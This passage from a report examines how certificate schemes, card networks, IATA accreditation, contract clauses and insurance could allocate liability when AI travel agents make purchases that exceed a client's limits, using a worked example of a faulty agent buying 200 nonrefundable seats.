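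Certificate schemes offer much less compensation. The US Federal Bridge's policy limits the government's liability to what federal tort law or a written contract provides. The industry's rules for *extended validation* certificates, which confirm a website owner's legal identity, let a certification authority cap its liability at no less than $2,000 per certificate for each party that relied on it. That minimum might cover one airline ticket bought from an impostor, but not repeated purchases over a month.

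Card networks are unusual because they can move money as well as make rules. The bank that issued Dana's card can reverse a disputed payment through the network and reclaim the money from the merchant's bank. But the US $50 limit on a cardholder's liability applies only to unauthorized use. That excludes charges by someone with apparent authority and charges that benefited the cardholder, so a 1,350-euro purchase by an agency that Dana asked to book a trip may not count as unauthorized. An employer with at least ten cards from one issuer can also agree with the issuer on a higher limit for the employer's liability.

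### Separate contracts or common rules

Two companies can tailor an agreement to their business. Birch and Cedar could agree that Cedar will reject any fare above a signed ceiling and refund the ticket if it fails to do so. They could also name the log that counts as evidence and the court that will hear disputes. But as with cross-certificates, companies with many partners need far fewer agreements if they join a common scheme.

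Air travel already has a common scheme for travel agencies. Many are accredited by IATA, the airlines' trade association, and sell its members' tickets under a standard agreement. They pay through a shared billing system and may have to provide a bank guarantee. If an agency issues a ticket incorrectly, the airline can bill it for the difference. IATA could add rules for AI agents' spending limits, which would cover far more companies than Birch and Cedar could reach alone. But employers like Alder do not belong to the scheme.

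Common rules also take longer to agree on, and members tend to accept only modest liability toward companies they did not choose. University federations can manage with almost no liability because a failed login seldom causes much loss. A federation that authorized purchases by AI travel agents would need either higher liability limits or a fund to pay for mistakes.

### Terms and insurance for agents

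Terms written specifically for agents have so far dealt mostly with access, as Amazon's do. UNCITRAL encourages companies to also agree in advance on attribution and unexpected results. For Alder and Birch, a useful clause would state whose record of Dana's limits prevails if their records differ. It could also make Birch pay for any purchase that exceeds a limit it received.

Such a clause is easier to enforce if Alder can tell which company ran each agent. King and colleagues recommend tying an agent's identifier to an accountable operator, and their framework requires each trust domain to set its own rules for audit evidence.

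Insurance could cover losses that exceed what a small agency can afford. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI product performs worse than expected. This cover depends on a measured decline in performance, so if Birch's agent had always made mistakes in 3 percent of bookings, one more wrong ticket might not be covered.

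Other insurers are withdrawing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. That insurance mostly covers injuries and property damage anyway, so Birch would more likely need *professional liability* cover, which pays for mistakes in a company's services. It would have to check that policy for a similar exclusion.

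### Whether contracts can replace technical checks

If Birch has promised to pay for every ticket that breaks a client's limits, Cedar may see little reason to check those limits itself. Skipping the check can be sensible for a single refundable fare, but it works much less well when software repeats a mistake.

Suppose a faulty update makes Birch's agent ignore limits over a weekend, and it buys 200 nonrefundable seats for Alder's employees at 1,350 euros each. Alder has already paid the 270,000 euros. Its contract with Birch limits compensation to the past year's fees, which were 40,000 euros. Birch then goes bankrupt, and its creditors receive 10 percent of what it owes them:

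$$\min(270{,}000,\ 40{,}000) \times 0.10 = 4{,}000$$

Alder recovers 4,000 euros. A bank guarantee or insurance would increase that amount, but a check at Cedar would have blocked all 200 seats.

Alder also has to prove what happened. Without signed records, Birch can claim it never received the limits. Alder can produce a log showing it sent them, but a signed record would be more convincing because Alder could have edited its log. A contract can require both companies to keep their logs and hand them over in a dispute, but it can't restore a record that nobody made.

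A contract is little help to Alder against a company that never agreed to it. If Alder's agent finds a small hotel during a job, the only terms may be those on the hotel's website. The agent could well bind Alder by clicking "I agree", since courts would probably attribute the click to the company using the software. Terms in an Agent Card less clearly bind a company whose agent merely read them, because US courts generally look for reasonable notice and some sign of consent.

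Contracts and technical checks work better together. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a rule for transmission errors, separate from section 14. If Birch and Cedar agree on a procedure for detecting such errors, and only Cedar fails to follow it, Birch can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. The agreement would therefore give Cedar a financial reason to run the check every time.

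Contracts also set limits that apply after the sale, such as how long Cedar may keep Dana's passport number. If Cedar breaks its promise, Dana may receive compensation.
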